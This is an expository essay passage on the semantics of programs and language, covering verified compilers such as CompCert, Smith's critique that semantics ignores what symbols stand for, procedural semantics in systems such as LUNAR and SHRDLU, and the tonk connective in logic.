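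Before these methods became common, people often defined a language by writing an interpreter for it, sometimes in the same language, as the Lisp 1.5 manual did. John Reynolds showed in *Definitional Interpreters for Higher-Order Programming Languages* (1972) that such a definition can leave basic facts about the language undecided.

His best-known example concerns the order of evaluation. Take a function that ignores its argument and returns 1, and apply it to a computation that never ends. Some languages work out the argument first, so the program runs forever. Others work out an argument only when the function needs it, so the program returns 1. An interpreter might contain this line for applying a function F to an argument A:

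value(F applied to A) = value(F) applied to value(A)

The right-hand side of the line is itself a function applied to an argument, value(A). The defined language therefore works out arguments first if the interpreter's language does, and waits if that language waits. Since the line is true in both cases, a reader who doesn't already know the order can't learn it from the definition.

Reynolds solved this by rewriting the interpreter so that each function also receives a continuation, which represents what remains to be done with its result. The interpreter's text then specifies which part comes first, so it defines the same language regardless of the order in which the language it is written in evaluates arguments. The original problem resembles Smith's device in the backyard, which was supposed to do whatever it did. Reynolds could fix it without mentioning anything outside the machine because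 the missing information was about the order of processing.

### What a compiler can be proved to do

If two languages each have a semantics, it is possible to prove that a compiler translates correctly from one to the other. *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes such a proof for CompCert, which translates most of C into machine code. The program Coq checked the proof.

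Suppose CompCert translates a source program S into machine code T. If S never does anything that the semantics of C leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero, CompCert's correctness theorem guarantees that every observable behaviour of T is one the semantics allows for S. Observable behaviour means the program's inputs and outputs, in order, and whether it stops. The semantics can allow several behaviours for S because C sometimes leaves the order of evaluation to the compiler. The theorem does not apply when CompCert fails to translate a program.

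*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen, Eide and colleagues, 2011) shows how a language's semantics can help find compiler bugs. The researchers wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs without undefined or unspecified behaviour, so each program has only one right output. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. The researchers translated the same program with several compilers and settings and compared the checksums. If two differed, at least one translation was wrong, so they could detect errors without working out the right output in advance.

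"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. In CompCert, the tests found wrong translations only in parts that its correctness proof did not yet cover. By early 2011, about six years of processor time had found no wrong translation in the version then under development.

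They did find another kind of fault in CompCert. For programs that needed a lot of temporary memory, it produced a PowerPC instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. CompCert's description of the PowerPC had left out this limit, so the proof was valid but described a processor without it. The assembler, which turns such instructions into bits, rejected the output, so no faulty program ran.

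Researchers have since verified compilers for other languages. *CakeML* (Kumar, Myreen, Norrish and colleagues, 2014) presents a compiler for a version of the functional language ML, with a proof that also covers the compiler's own machine code. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee, Hur and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that checks individual LLVM optimisations. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines where errors could still get past CompCert's proof, including in its models of the source and target languages.

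### Denotations that stay inside the machine

CompCert's theorem can guarantee that the variable current-floor changes from 7 to 6, even if the lift is stuck on floor 9. According to Smith, a reader of the program would naturally take "current-floor" to stand for the floor where the lift is, but the standard semantics associates it with a place in memory or an integer.

He makes this complaint about the whole field in a late draft of *Computational Reflections*, whose wording may differ from the published book's. He says computer scientists have taken words such as "reference", "denotation" and "meaning", which used to concern things in the world, and redefined them to concern what happens inside the machine. He holds that this applies equally to operational, denotational and axiomatic semantics, which use different techniques to describe the same internal behaviour.

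Smith's main example is a program that checks whether two students attend the same university. Suppose somebody accidentally gave Michigan State and Montana State the same label, MSU. One student attends Michigan State and the other Montana State. The program compares the labels in their records and, because they match, answers TRUE. The right answer is FALSE, but according to Smith the standard semantics would count TRUE as correct.

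A language theorist could reply that the semantics isn't meant to cover this. When she calls the run correct, she means that the machine did what the text of the program requires, and whoever maintains the records is to blame for the label. Smith accepts that nobody can prevent all such mistakes. But he objects to a semantics that has no place for the fact that makes the answer wrong, which leaves programmers and users to supply it from their own unstated understanding. He expects that to become less reliable as people hand over more programming to machine learning.

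In *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, Rapaport (2015) raises the same issue for algorithms in general. He asks whether one can characterise an algorithm entirely by its internal workings or must also mention a purpose in the outside world.

Smith suggests following logic and claiming only that a program's answers are sound, meaning they follow from its assumptions. In logic, a name stands for one thing, so if MSU stands for Michigan State, the record of the student in Montana is false. The two records still imply that the students attend the same university, so TRUE is a valid conclusion from a false premise, like the conclusion that February has 30 days. Under Smith's remedy, the program would therefore still answer TRUE, but people would claim only that this answer follows from the records.

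The reverse case, which Smith mentions more briefly, supports him better. Suppose one university has two labels, MSU and MICHIGAN-STATE, and two of its students' records use different labels. The program answers FALSE. Both records are true this time, but the answer doesn't follow from them, because two names can stand for the same thing. The program's reasoning is logically unsound, although the program still does exactly what its text requires. Smith would let programmers state that labels and universities match one to one. FALSE would then follow, and everyone could see which assumption to check.

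### Deference

Smith calls the relation between a symbol and what it stands for "deferential", because facts about the thing set the standard that the symbol and the machine have to meet. If a program meant to list prime numbers prints "38", the output is wrong because the number those characters stand for isn't prime.

Smith points out that a simulation of traffic in Bangalore would still be about Bangalore if someone ran it inside a lead vault. The facts that make the simulation accurate or inaccurate lie outside the vault and have no effect on the circuits, so a complete description of what happens inside would omit them.

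A pattern of bits can also set the standard for which number is correct. Programmers use numbers as masks, which pick out particular bits in memory. To pick out the lowest three bits, a programmer needs the number seven, which is 111 in binary. If she uses eight, which is 1000, the mistake is hers and not the machine's, because she was using the number to describe a pattern of bits.

Smith uses this difference to answer the objection that denotational semantics maps the numeral 5 to the number five, which isn't inside any machine. He replies that programmers take the numeral to stand for the number, whereas theorists use the number to model what is in memory. The theorists' number therefore has to fit the numeral.

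This reply seems too strong for arithmetic. If a language definition maps "+" to addition on integers of any size and a compiler produces code that gets a sum wrong, language theorists will blame the compiler and use arithmetic to show the error. They are then judging the machine by facts about numbers, as Smith wants.

His complaint is stronger for names that programmers choose themselves. This is his example, in a dialect of Lisp:

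(define factorial (lambda (x) (if (= x 1) 1 (factorial (- x 1)))))

A programmer defining factorial has forgotten to multiply by x. Given 5, the procedure counts down to 1 and returns 1 instead of 120. Under the standard semantics, this is a valid definition of a function that returns 1 for every positive integer. People call it wrong because "factorial" already had a meaning before anyone wrote the program. Smith would treat the code as a false claim about the factorial function. He admits with some embarrassment that his own dialects would have accepted it as a definition, because they too did not account for meanings that programmers bring with them.

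Smith and the theorists struggled even to recognise each other's subject. He once invited Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, two prominent specialists, to write a denotational semantics for 2-Lisp. He was astonished that their analysis merged numerals with numbers, because he had built the language to keep the two distinct. He describes the episode as a clash of cultures rather than a blunder on their part, and the collaboration went no further.

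### The moon, Mars and the limits of proof

Smith had made a related argument about whole systems in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper prompted by the risk of accidental nuclear war. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported radar reflections from the rising moon as a large number of Soviet missiles on their way to the United States. The officers who assessed the threat doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York.

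Designers always work from a model of the world, and the model at Thule had left out the moon. Smith argued that a proof of correctness compares a program with its specification, and because both rest on the same model, the proof can't reveal what the model omits. He preferred to speak of relative consistency instead of correctness. He also observed that a model always leaves things out, whereas an action affects the actual world, including whatever the model left out.

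The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 is a different kind of case. A program on the ground calculated the effect of each thruster firing for the navigators. According to the Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board's *Phase I Report* (1999), the program gave its results in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software processed them as newton-seconds. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated the effect by that factor. They had planned for the spacecraft to pass about 226 kilometres above Mars. It passed at about 57 kilometres, below the minimum of about 80 that engineers thought it could survive.

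Both programs could have run exactly as the semantics of their languages requires, since that semantics treats the values in the file as bare numbers. But here the interface specification defined what the numbers meant. It required newton-seconds, and the ground program didn't comply. A proof that checked this program against the whole specification, including units, would have exposed the mistake, whereas a similar proof at Thule would not have exposed the omission of the moon.

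James Fetzer started a more heated dispute with *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished an algorithm, which is a logical structure, from a program running on a physical machine. People can prove theorems about algorithms, but how a machine will behave when it runs a program is an empirical matter, because the machine might not fit the description the proof assumes. He concluded that nobody can verify a running program with mathematical certainty.

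Ten computer scientists protested in a joint letter to *Communications of the ACM*, which had published Fetzer's article. They called it ill-informed and said that Fetzer had misrepresented what people who verify programs are trying to do. Dobson and Randell (1989), in *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality*, were more sympathetic. They argued that specialists might take the limits of proof for granted, but the public had a different impression. The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), compared the dispute to a familiar question in applied mathematics, where a proof concerns a mathematical model and someone still has to ask how well the model fits.

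The oversized PowerPC instruction in CompCert is the kind of failure Fetzer had in mind, but it doesn't show that such proofs are pointless, given how the other compilers fared. Fetzer doubted whether the machine behaves as the language's semantics requires, whereas Smith's program for comparing universities raises a problem even when the machine does.

### Writing down the assumptions

Engineers have their own way of connecting a program to the world. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed it in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995) and *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). They separate three kinds of statement:

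- a requirement R, which describes what people want to be true in the world;
- a specification S, which describes what the machine must do, and mentions only events that the machine can detect or control;
- domain assumptions K, which describe how the world behaves whatever the machine does.

The engineer then has to show that K and S together entail R. One of their examples is a zoo turnstile, with the requirement that no more people enter than have paid. The machine can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock the barrier, but it can't detect whether somebody is inside the zoo. The engineer therefore needs an assumption to derive the requirement, for example that nobody gets in without pushing the barrier.

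The same method works for Smith's universities. R is that the program answers TRUE if and only if the two students attend the same university. S is that it answers TRUE if and only if the labels in their records match. K has three parts: each record contains a label of the university that the student attends, no two universities share a label, and no university has two. The proof goes in both directions:

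1. Suppose the program answers TRUE. By S, the labels match. Each is a label of that student's university, and no two universities share a label, so the students attend the same one.
2. Suppose the students attend the same university. It has only one label, so the labels in their records match, and by S the program answers TRUE.

When Michigan State and Montana State share a label, the second part of K is false. The program still meets S, and K and S still entail R, but R fails. In the reverse case, where one university has two labels, the third part of K is false. An engineer can therefore identify exactly what went wrong in each case, which Smith said the standard semantics did not allow.

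Zave and Jackson also require engineers to write explanations, called designations, of what each basic term stands for in the world, using ordinary language. For the turnstile, one designation explains what counts as a push. Someone has to write designations for each system, because no general semantics of C could include them. CompCert's theorem holds for every C program partly because it doesn't depend on what programmers mean by their variable names.

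This division of labour answers much of Smith's complaint, because the semantics of a language doesn't have to do work that engineers do outside it. His remaining objection is that the theory has no place for an interpretation of names. Logic also leaves the interpretation open, but it has a place for one, so logicians can ask what follows under every interpretation. Some languages have begun to provide something similar. In F#, programmers can attach units to numbers, and the compiler rejects a sum of newton-seconds and pound-force seconds. But the compiler can't check the units in a file from another program that contains only numbers, which is what the orbiter's navigators had.

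Jackson and Zave's scheme helps less with the problem Smith described in 1985. K is itself a model of the world, so K and S can provably entail R even when K is false or omits something that matters. The designers at Thule might have written down the assumption that only missiles return strong radar echoes from beyond the horizon. A colleague who read it might have asked what else could return one, but neither the proof nor the machine would have prompted that question.

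## Theories on which meaning is a procedure

Jackson and Zave rely on engineers who can explain a program's terms in ordinary English, which does not explain how English words get their meaning. In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers in AI and psychology proposed that the meaning of an expression is the procedure a system runs to check it, compute it or carry it out. If they were right, anyone who has the procedure has the meaning, without needing a separate account of what the symbols stand for.

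### A question about moon rocks

William Woods developed this idea in his 1967 doctoral thesis, which dealt with questions about airline timetables. He recalls in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (1978) that he turned to the philosophy of language because he wanted a method that didn't depend on how a particular database was organised. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had explained the meaning of a sentence by the conditions under which it is true. Woods represented those conditions as procedures that a machine could run, and called the result procedural semantics.

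His best-known system, LUNAR, answered geologists' typed questions about the chemical analysis of rocks from the Apollo 11 mission. For "Does every sample contain silicon?", it works roughly as follows:

1. A parser identifies "every sample" as the subject, "contain" as the verb and "silicon" as the object.
2. A rule covers sentences in which the subject is a sample, the verb is "have" or "contain", and the object is an element, oxide or isotope. It supplies the pattern (CONTAIN x y).
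3. The database's code for silicon, SIO2, replaces y. The phrase "every sample" doesn't name a particular rock, so a variable X replaces x, and the system puts a quantifier in front: (FOR EVERY X / SAMPLE ; (CONTAIN X SIO2)).
4. The command TEST runs this expression as a Lisp program. It fetches the samples one at a time and checks whether the database records silicon in each.

A logician can read the expression in step 3 as a formula, and Lisp can run it. Woods wrote that the procedure such an expression would execute was the ultimate definition of its meaning.

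The method also captures differences that are easy to miss in English. "Every sample contains some element" becomes a search through the samples for an element in each. "There is some element that every sample contains" becomes a search through the elements for one found in every sample. If one sample contained only iron and another only silicon, the first search would succeed and the second would fail.

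In a 1971 demonstration, LUNAR answered 78% of the questions correctly. Another 12% failed because of clerical slips, such as wrong dictionary entries, and 10% because of serious problems in parsing or interpretation. The users had no instructions about phrasing, although Woods excluded comparative questions and anything the database didn't cover.

### Blocks and steeples

Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU held conversations about a simulated robot arm and toy blocks on a table. In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973), Winograd explains that he stored the simple facts of the scene, such as that a certain block was red, as a list, but wrote much of the program's other knowledge as procedures.

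In Winograd's sample conversation with SHRDLU, a user defines a "steeple" as a stack that contains two green cubes and a pyramid. SHRDLU reports that there are no steeples on the table. When the user tells it to build one, it clears one green cube, puts the other on top and adds a pyramid. SHRDLU uses the same definition to recognise steeples and to plan how to build one.

But SHRDLU couldn't reason about its own procedures. It answered "I don't know" when the user asked whether a pyramid could support a pyramid. Winograd explains that the scene contained no example, and that the system couldn't examine the programs that determined what it could do.

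Woods had designed his notation to avoid this limitation. A separate program could treat the formula about silicon as an object to reason about, and derive the answer from a general statement that every sample contains some of each element, without looking up any rocks. This matters for infinite collections, which a search can never finish checking. But a program that does this isn't running the procedure that is supposed to be the formula's meaning. Someone has to explain why both methods answer the same question, and the obvious explanation is that both are ways of finding out whether every sample contains silicon.

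### Compiling a sentence and running it

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird extended the idea to human language in *Procedural Semantics* (1977). He compared a listener to a computer that compiles a program and then executes it. On this account, someone who hears "Pass the salt" understands it by compiling it into a procedure, but can still decide not to run that procedure. Someone who understands a question likewise has a way of looking for the answer, even if they never start looking.

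This theory has advantages over one based only on truth. It can account for questions and commands, which people understand even though they are neither true nor false. It also connects meaning with something that could happen in a person's head. In *Procedural Semantics*, Suppes praised what logicians had achieved by using sets to represent meanings, but he thought their approach clearly inadequate as a final account, and the reason he favoured was psychological.

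A procedural theory doesn't have to equate meaning with what a person has done. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, groups procedural semantics with philosophical theories on which a symbol's meaning depends on its role in a mind or computer. On these theories, that role includes what a thought would have caused in other circumstances, so an expression that nobody has ever used can still have a meaning.

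### Designation as dependence

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, defined designation itself in terms of processes in *Physical Symbol Systems* (1980). His definition can be put as follows:

> X designates Y relative to a process P if P's behaviour, when it takes X as input, depends on Y.

For example, LUNAR's name for one of the rocks is S10046. When the CONTAIN procedure receives this name, its answer depends on a row in the database, so S10046 designates that row. The row came from a chemist's analysis of the rock. If the rock had been different, the row and the answer would have been too, so S10046 also designates the rock. A strength of the definition is that it explains how a symbol inside a computer can be about something outside it.

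But the answer also depends on the chemist's instruments and on the typist who entered the results, and nobody would say that S10046 designates the typist. To serve as a full theory of designation, the definition therefore needs a further way to determine which of the things the answer depends on is the one the symbol designates.

A typing mistake is a harder case for Newell's definition. Suppose the typist enters the analysis of a different rock in the row for S10046. LUNAR's answer then depends on that other rock, so by Newell's definition S10046 now designates it and the answer is right. A geologist would say that S10046 still stands for the original rock and that the answer is wrong. To agree with her, one would have to restrict the definition to cases where the process works as it should, but the definition was supposed to help explain what working as it should means.

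Numbers are also a problem for Newell's definition. The number three couldn't have been different, so it is unclear what it would mean for Lisp's evaluator to depend on it. The evaluator does depend on the numeral 3, both when it processes 3 and when it processes '3. The definition therefore supports the defence of EVAL that holds that numerals designate themselves.

### Fodor's two objections

The philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked procedural semantics in *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978). In *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991), Dennett describes Fodor's target as AI in general and procedural semantics in particular.

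His objection to the comparison with compiling can be set out step by step:

1. On the procedural theory, a person understands an English sentence by compiling it into machine code or something like it.
2. A compiler translates one set of symbols into another.
3. Machine code consists of instructions about the machine, such as fetching the contents of one memory location and comparing them with another.
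4. The English sentence is about rocks, or the weather, or somebody's aunt.
5. So either the translation has changed the subject, or the machine code is also about rocks and the theorist still has to explain how.

LUNAR shows why the objection is strong. Woods says that the names in his notation denote objects in the database and that its statements are true or false in the database. If someone replaced the geologists' table with a table of recipes in which S10046 is a soup and SIO2 is salt, the machine would carry out the same instructions, but the question would be about cooking.

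Some of Smith's colleagues wanted to skip logic and "do semantics directly" in a computer model. Smith similarly replied that the model's structures need interpreting too. For example, a theorist might propose that a listener's mind contains a structure for the focus of the conversation. She then has to distinguish that structure from the thing the conversation is focused on, and explain how the two are related.

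A procedural theorist could try to connect the procedures to the world through the senses. The meaning of "chair" would then be a procedure that takes input from a camera or an eye and determines whether a chair is there. George Miller and Johnson-Laird described perceptual tests for many everyday words in *Language and Perception* (1976).

Fodor objected that this revives verificationism, the view that a statement's meaning is the method of finding out whether it is true. Philosophers had mostly abandoned it by the 1970s, partly because nobody had managed to define ordinary words by how things look or feel. Fodor's paper cites *Perceiving* (1957) by Roderick Chisholm, who had pressed this difficulty. A white wall looks red under a red lamp, so "white" can't simply mean "looks white". A theorist can add "in normal light", but light is a physical thing, so the definition no longer mentions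 only how things look.

A word's meaning can also stay the same when the test for applying it changes. Doctors have adopted new tests for tuberculosis several times, and they regard the later ones as better ways of detecting the same disease. If the test were the meaning of "tuberculosis", each new test would have given the word a new meaning, and no test could have been better than another at detecting tuberculosis.

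Together, the objections show that procedures confined to the machine don't connect its symbols to the world, and that using tests to make the connection leaves the symbols' meaning dependent on those tests.

### What the replies save

Johnson-Laird replied the same year with *What's Wrong with Grandma's Guide to Procedural Semantics*, and Fodor answered briefly with *In Reply to Philip Johnson-Laird* (1979).

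The distinction between compiling and executing gives Johnson-Laird a good answer to a crude form of the charge of verificationism. Someone can understand "There is a beetle under that stone" without lifting the stone. She may check the sentence, but she may also believe it, draw conclusions from it or ignore it. But if the compiled procedure is still a way of checking the sentence, Fodor's objection about tests applies whether or not she runs it.

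The distinction doesn't help with the objection about machine code, because a compiled procedure that nobody runs is still a set of symbols, and someone still has to explain how it is about a beetle. In *Mental models and meaning*, Fowler concludes that Johnson-Laird's later views dissolve the historical objections, but that his account of how meaning relates to the outside world fails.

Woods had already distinguished what a general theory of meaning needs from what LUNAR needed. LUNAR had to answer questions, so it needed a procedure for listing every member of a class. Woods wrote that understanding a noun requires only a procedure for recognising a member, and that understanding a command requires only a procedure for recognising when someone has carried it out. So a person can know what "Climb Everest" means without being able to climb it.

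He went further in *Procedural semantics as a theory of meaning* (1981), where he allowed the procedures to be abstract, so nobody has to be able to execute them. For "A dinosaur once stood here", the procedure might be to visit each moment of the past and look for a dinosaur on this spot. No one can do that, but a person might still understand what it would involve. The revised theory therefore isn't restricted to what people can test.

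However, the abstract procedure contains the step "look for a dinosaur". That step is correct only if it succeeds when there is a dinosaur and fails when there isn't, so anyone who specifies the step must already know what "dinosaur" stands for. This brings the theory back towards the truth conditions that Woods took from Carnap.

The revision does allow for mistakes. Suppose a programmer writes CONTAIN so that it reads the column for iron whenever someone asks about silicon. If the meaning of "contains silicon" is the procedure that LUNAR actually runs, the phrase now means "contains iron", and LUNAR's answers are correct. If the meaning is instead an abstract procedure that the programmer failed to implement, the answers may be wrong. But LUNAR's behaviour fits more than one abstract procedure, just as the woman's past sums fitted both addition and quus, so one has to ask what the geologists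 or the programmer meant.

When Woods reported that LUNAR had answered 78% of the questions correctly, he was comparing its answers with what the geologists had meant by their questions. So he counted the clerical slips as failures, although each dictionary entry, right or wrong, determined which procedure the machine ran.

The objections leave intact a plausible theory of how people and machines use meanings. Woods's procedures explain how someone can get from a new sentence to an answer, which a list of truth conditions alone does not. The objections count against using the procedures to replace an account of what words stand for, and Smith never used them that way.

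### No notation without denotation

Other AI researchers argued for designation because they wanted to understand their own programs. In the 1970s, many programs stored knowledge as networks of labelled links. A link from "swan" to "white" might mean that all swans are white, that swans are usually white, or that white swans exist. The program followed the link the same way whichever its author meant.

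Patrick Hayes argued in *In Defence of Logic* (1977) that comparisons between notations for representing knowledge will be superficial without an account of what the notations mean. He thought the models logicians use to define entailment could provide such an account. Hayes also separated logic from the slow theorem-proving programs that had damaged its reputation, since a person can use logic to state what a structure means without using a theorem prover to process it.

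Drew McDermott turned the demand into a slogan in *Tarskian Semantics, or No Notation Without Denotation!* (1978), named after the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how to define truth for formal languages. McDermott had already warned in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976) about programmers who call a procedure UNDERSTAND and then assume that it understands. He suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood. Woods was careful to note that his procedure CONTAIN shared its name with the English word only by an "accident" of mnemonic design.

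LUNAR's treatment of plural nouns shows why an explicit account of meaning helps. Its notation has a quantifier, GEN, for plurals like the one in "Breccias contain titanium". Woods observed that such plurals sometimes mean all and sometimes only some, but unless a higher operator directed otherwise, LUNAR ran GEN the same way it ran EVERY. If the procedure is the meaning, the two quantifiers then mean the same thing. A separate specification of what GEN stands for would let a geologist point to a breccia without titanium and ask whether LUNAR was right to answer "no".

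Fernandes, Ritchie and Moffat (1995) report in *A Formal Reconstruction of Procedural Semantics* that nobody had given the notation as a whole a completely precise semantics, and that the published descriptions relied heavily on its implementation in Lisp. They supplied a formal definition almost three decades after Woods's thesis.

McDermott partly changed his mind in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). He and Hayes had hoped researchers could first write down in logic what people know about the everyday world, and then write the programs that use this knowledge. McDermott now doubted this could work, because much of human thinking isn't deduction. A mechanic who guesses that a car won't start because its battery is flat hasn't deduced this from what he knows. Researchers also couldn't easily tell whether they had written down the right knowledge until they had a program that used it.

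Wilks (1990), in *Form and content in semantics*, examined McDermott's successive positions and reluctantly concluded that McDermott had never been right. But much of the 1978 slogan still holds despite McDermott's retreat. The mechanic's guess is right if the battery is flat, and to judge it one has to know what "the battery is flat" stands for. McDermott gave up the hope that deduction would explain how good guesses are made, and the order of work that this hope had suggested.

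### Two algorithms, one value

The logician Yiannis Moschovakis gave procedures and designation separate roles. He started from a distinction Gottlob Frege made in 1892. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both designate the planet Venus, but a person can understand both phrases without knowing this. Frege concluded that each phrase also has a sense, a way of presenting what it designates. It was less clear what kind of thing a sense is.

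In *Sense and Denotation as Algorithm and Value* (1994), Moschovakis proposed that the sense of an expression is an algorithm and its denotation is the value the algorithm computes. For a sentence, the value is true or false.

For example, there are at least two ways to find the largest number that divides both 48 and 36:

- Start at 36 and work down until a number divides both. This takes 25 attempts and ends at 12.
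- Subtract the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. The pair 48 and 36 becomes 12 and 36, then 12 and 24, then 12 and 12.

These algorithms compute the same function, so on Moschovakis's theory two expressions that describe them have the same denotation but different senses. Someone might understand both expressions and still be surprised that the algorithms always give the same result.

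LUNAR provides a similar pair of procedures. Woods tested "exactly three samples contain silicon" by counting the samples that did and comparing the total with three. He noted that combining a test for "at least three" with one for "not more than three" would also have worked, but less efficiently. The two procedures give the same answer for every set of samples, so Moschovakis's theory can distinguish them but a theory based only on when the sentence is true can't.

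*Making Computational Sense of Montague's Intensional Logic* takes a related approach to the logician Richard Montague's account of English. It translates Montague's logic into Lisp and explains the logic's main concepts by comparing them with concepts from computing.

Moschovakis avoids Fodor's objection about machine code because his algorithms start from basic operations and relations that already have denotations. In the example above, "divides" stands for a relation between numbers before anyone combines it with other terms. His algorithms also need not be ones a machine could run. A single step may check all the whole numbers at once, which is necessary for a sentence about every whole number to have an algorithm as its sense.

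On this theory, the subtraction algorithm correctly finds the largest common divisor because its value always matches that of another description, "the largest number that divides both". A mathematician has to prove that they match by comparing what the two expressions denote. If a programmer's mistake makes the machine return 6 for 48 and 36, the mathematician can show that the answer is wrong without deciding which algorithm the programmer intended.

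### Which procedure goes with "most"?

If two procedures can share a truth condition, psychologists can try to find out which one people use. The word "most" is a good test. Suppose that a screen shows blue and yellow dots, and someone has to decide whether most of the dots are blue. At least three procedures would give the right answer:

- estimate the number of blue dots and the number of other dots, and compare them;
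- estimate the total and the number of blue dots, subtract to find how many are not blue, and compare;
- pair each blue dot with a dot of another colour, and see whether any blue dots are left over.

Woods's notation allowed for "most", but he never implemented it in LUNAR. Anyone who did would have had to choose among procedures like these.

Paul Pietroski, Jeffrey Lidz, Tim Hunter and Justin Halberda tested whether people use pairing in *The Meaning of "Most"* (2009). They showed adults displays of blue and yellow dots for 200 milliseconds, too briefly to count them. The ratio of the two colours ranged from 1:2, which is easy to judge, to 9:10, which is hard. In some displays they scattered the dots at random. In others they arranged the dots in blue-yellow pairs and left the extra dots on their own, so that someone who used pairing would only have to notice their colour.

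People can estimate numbers at a glance, but their estimates become less precise as the numbers grow. Psychologists model this by assuming that the typical error in an estimate of n is a fixed fraction w of n. When someone compares estimates of m and n, the typical error in the difference is then

w × √(m² + n²)

If w is, say, 0.2, the typical error for 10 blue and 5 yellow dots is about 2.2. The true difference is 5, so the person should be right about 99% of the time. For 10 and 9 dots, the typical error is about 2.7 and the true difference is only 1, so she should be right about 64% of the time.

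The participants' accuracy fell in this way as the ratio approached 1:1, and arranging the scattered dots in pairs didn't help them. Pietroski and colleagues concluded that people were comparing estimates of number rather than looking for leftover dots. Participants did far better when all the blue dots were in one column and all the yellow dots in another, probably because they compared the lengths of the columns.

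In *Interface Transparency and the Psychosemantics of Most* (2011), Lidz and the same colleagues studied how people estimate the number of dots that aren't blue by varying the number of other colours on the screen. Earlier research had suggested that people can estimate the size of only about three groups at a glance, and that one of these is always the whole collection. With only blue and yellow dots, people could therefore estimate the number of yellow dots directly. With blue and four other colours, they couldn't estimate each of the other colours, but they could still subtract the number of blue dots from the total.

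If people used the direct method whenever they could, they should have done better with two colours than with five. They did about equally well, and their accuracy fitted the model based on subtraction, even though subtraction is less precise with two colours. Subtraction combines the error in the total with the error in the number of blue dots, and the error in the total is larger because the total is the larger number. Lidz and colleagues concluded that the meaning of "most" specifies a comparison with the total minus the blue dots, and that people tend to use the procedure closest to this specification.

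A sceptic can reply that the results are more about vision than meaning. Colours attract attention and "not blue" isn't a colour, so people may find it easier to select the blue dots and the whole collection than the non-blue dots, whatever the sentence means. People also change their procedure when sorting the dots into columns makes another one easier, and it would be odd to conclude that the sorting changes the meaning of "most". Lidz and colleagues can accept this, because they claim only that the meaning favours a particular procedure, not that people must use it.

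In both experiments, the researchers marked each answer right or wrong by the number of dots on the screen. So they had to settle when "most of the dots are blue" is true before they could compare the procedures.

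## Standards of correctness that do not mention designation

The researchers counted dots to mark answers about "most". Similarly, Smith thought people need an account of what a processor's symbols designate before they can call it correct or even incoherent. One logical connective poses a problem for the claim about incoherence, because logicians can explain what is wrong with its rules without mentioning truth or designation.

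### Tonk

Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk" in *The Runabout Inference-Ticket* (1960) to attack the idea that rules of inference alone can give a word like "and" its meaning. It has an introduction rule and an elimination rule:

- from A, infer A tonk B;
- from A tonk B, infer B.

The introduction rule copies one for "or", which leads from A to "A or B". The elimination rule copies one for "and", which leads from "A and B" to B. Together they lead from any sentence to any other:

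1. Snow is white (premise).
2. Snow is white tonk the moon is square (by tonk introduction).
3. The moon is square (by tonk elimination).

If people could give a connective a meaning just by laying down rules for it, Prior argued, they would have to accept tonk.

A defender of designation can explain why tonk fails. Suppose A is true and B is false. The introduction rule then preserves truth only if A tonk B is true, and the elimination rule only if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sentence Connectives in Formal Logic* (2010) calls tonk overdetermined for this reason. The only assignments of truth and falsity that respect both rules are the one that makes every sentence true and the one that makes every sentence false.

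### Belnap's test

In *Tonk, Plonk and Plink* (1962), Nuel Belnap criticised tonk by comparing its rules with those of the existing system. He required a new connective to be a conservative extension of that system, which means that its rules may allow new conclusions containing the connective but no new ones in the old vocabulary alone. Tonk fails because it lets people derive "the moon is square" from "snow is white", a step that doesn't contain "tonk" and wasn't possible before. "And" passes because anything people can derive with it in the old vocabulary, they could already derive without it.

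But the test does not check the old vocabulary. If the old system already contains tonk, everything follows from everything, so no further connective can add an inference and all of them pass. The invalid rule about January has the same effect. It lets a person infer P from Q and P ⊃ Q. The usual rules for ⊃ already let them infer P ⊃ Q from Q, so they can get from any Q to any P.

The old rules can also be too weak. Consider this formula, known as Peirce's law:

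((P ⊃ Q) ⊃ P) ⊃ P

The usual rules for ⊃ are modus ponens and a rule that allows inferring P ⊃ Q after deriving Q from the assumption P. These rules can't derive Peirce's law, ((P ⊃ Q) ⊃ P) ⊃ P. Adding the classical rules for "not" makes the law derivable, although "not" doesn't appear in it, so the rules for "not" fail Belnap's test. But the truth table for ⊃ makes the law true in every case. If P is true, the law is true because it ends in P. If P is false, then P ⊃ Q is true, so (P ⊃ Q) ⊃ P is false and the law is true. Someone who trusts the table will keep "not" and conclude that the original rules were too weak to derive a logical truth.

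Another difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that some pairs of connectives pass the test when added separately but fail it when added together. The test gives no reason to drop one rather than the other.

Tonk's derivation also relies on chaining two inferences, as Belnap noticed. Estrada-González and Romero-Rodríguez (2025), in *How we learned to stop worrying and love tonk*, describe a logic that Cook built in 2005, in which both tonk rules are valid but chaining them is not. A sentence in this logic can be true, false, both or neither. A tonk B is true exactly when A is true, and false exactly when B is false. An inference is valid if it always preserves either truth from premise to conclusion or falsity from conclusion to premise. Tonk introduction always preserves truth and tonk elimination always preserves falsity, but the step from A to B does neither.

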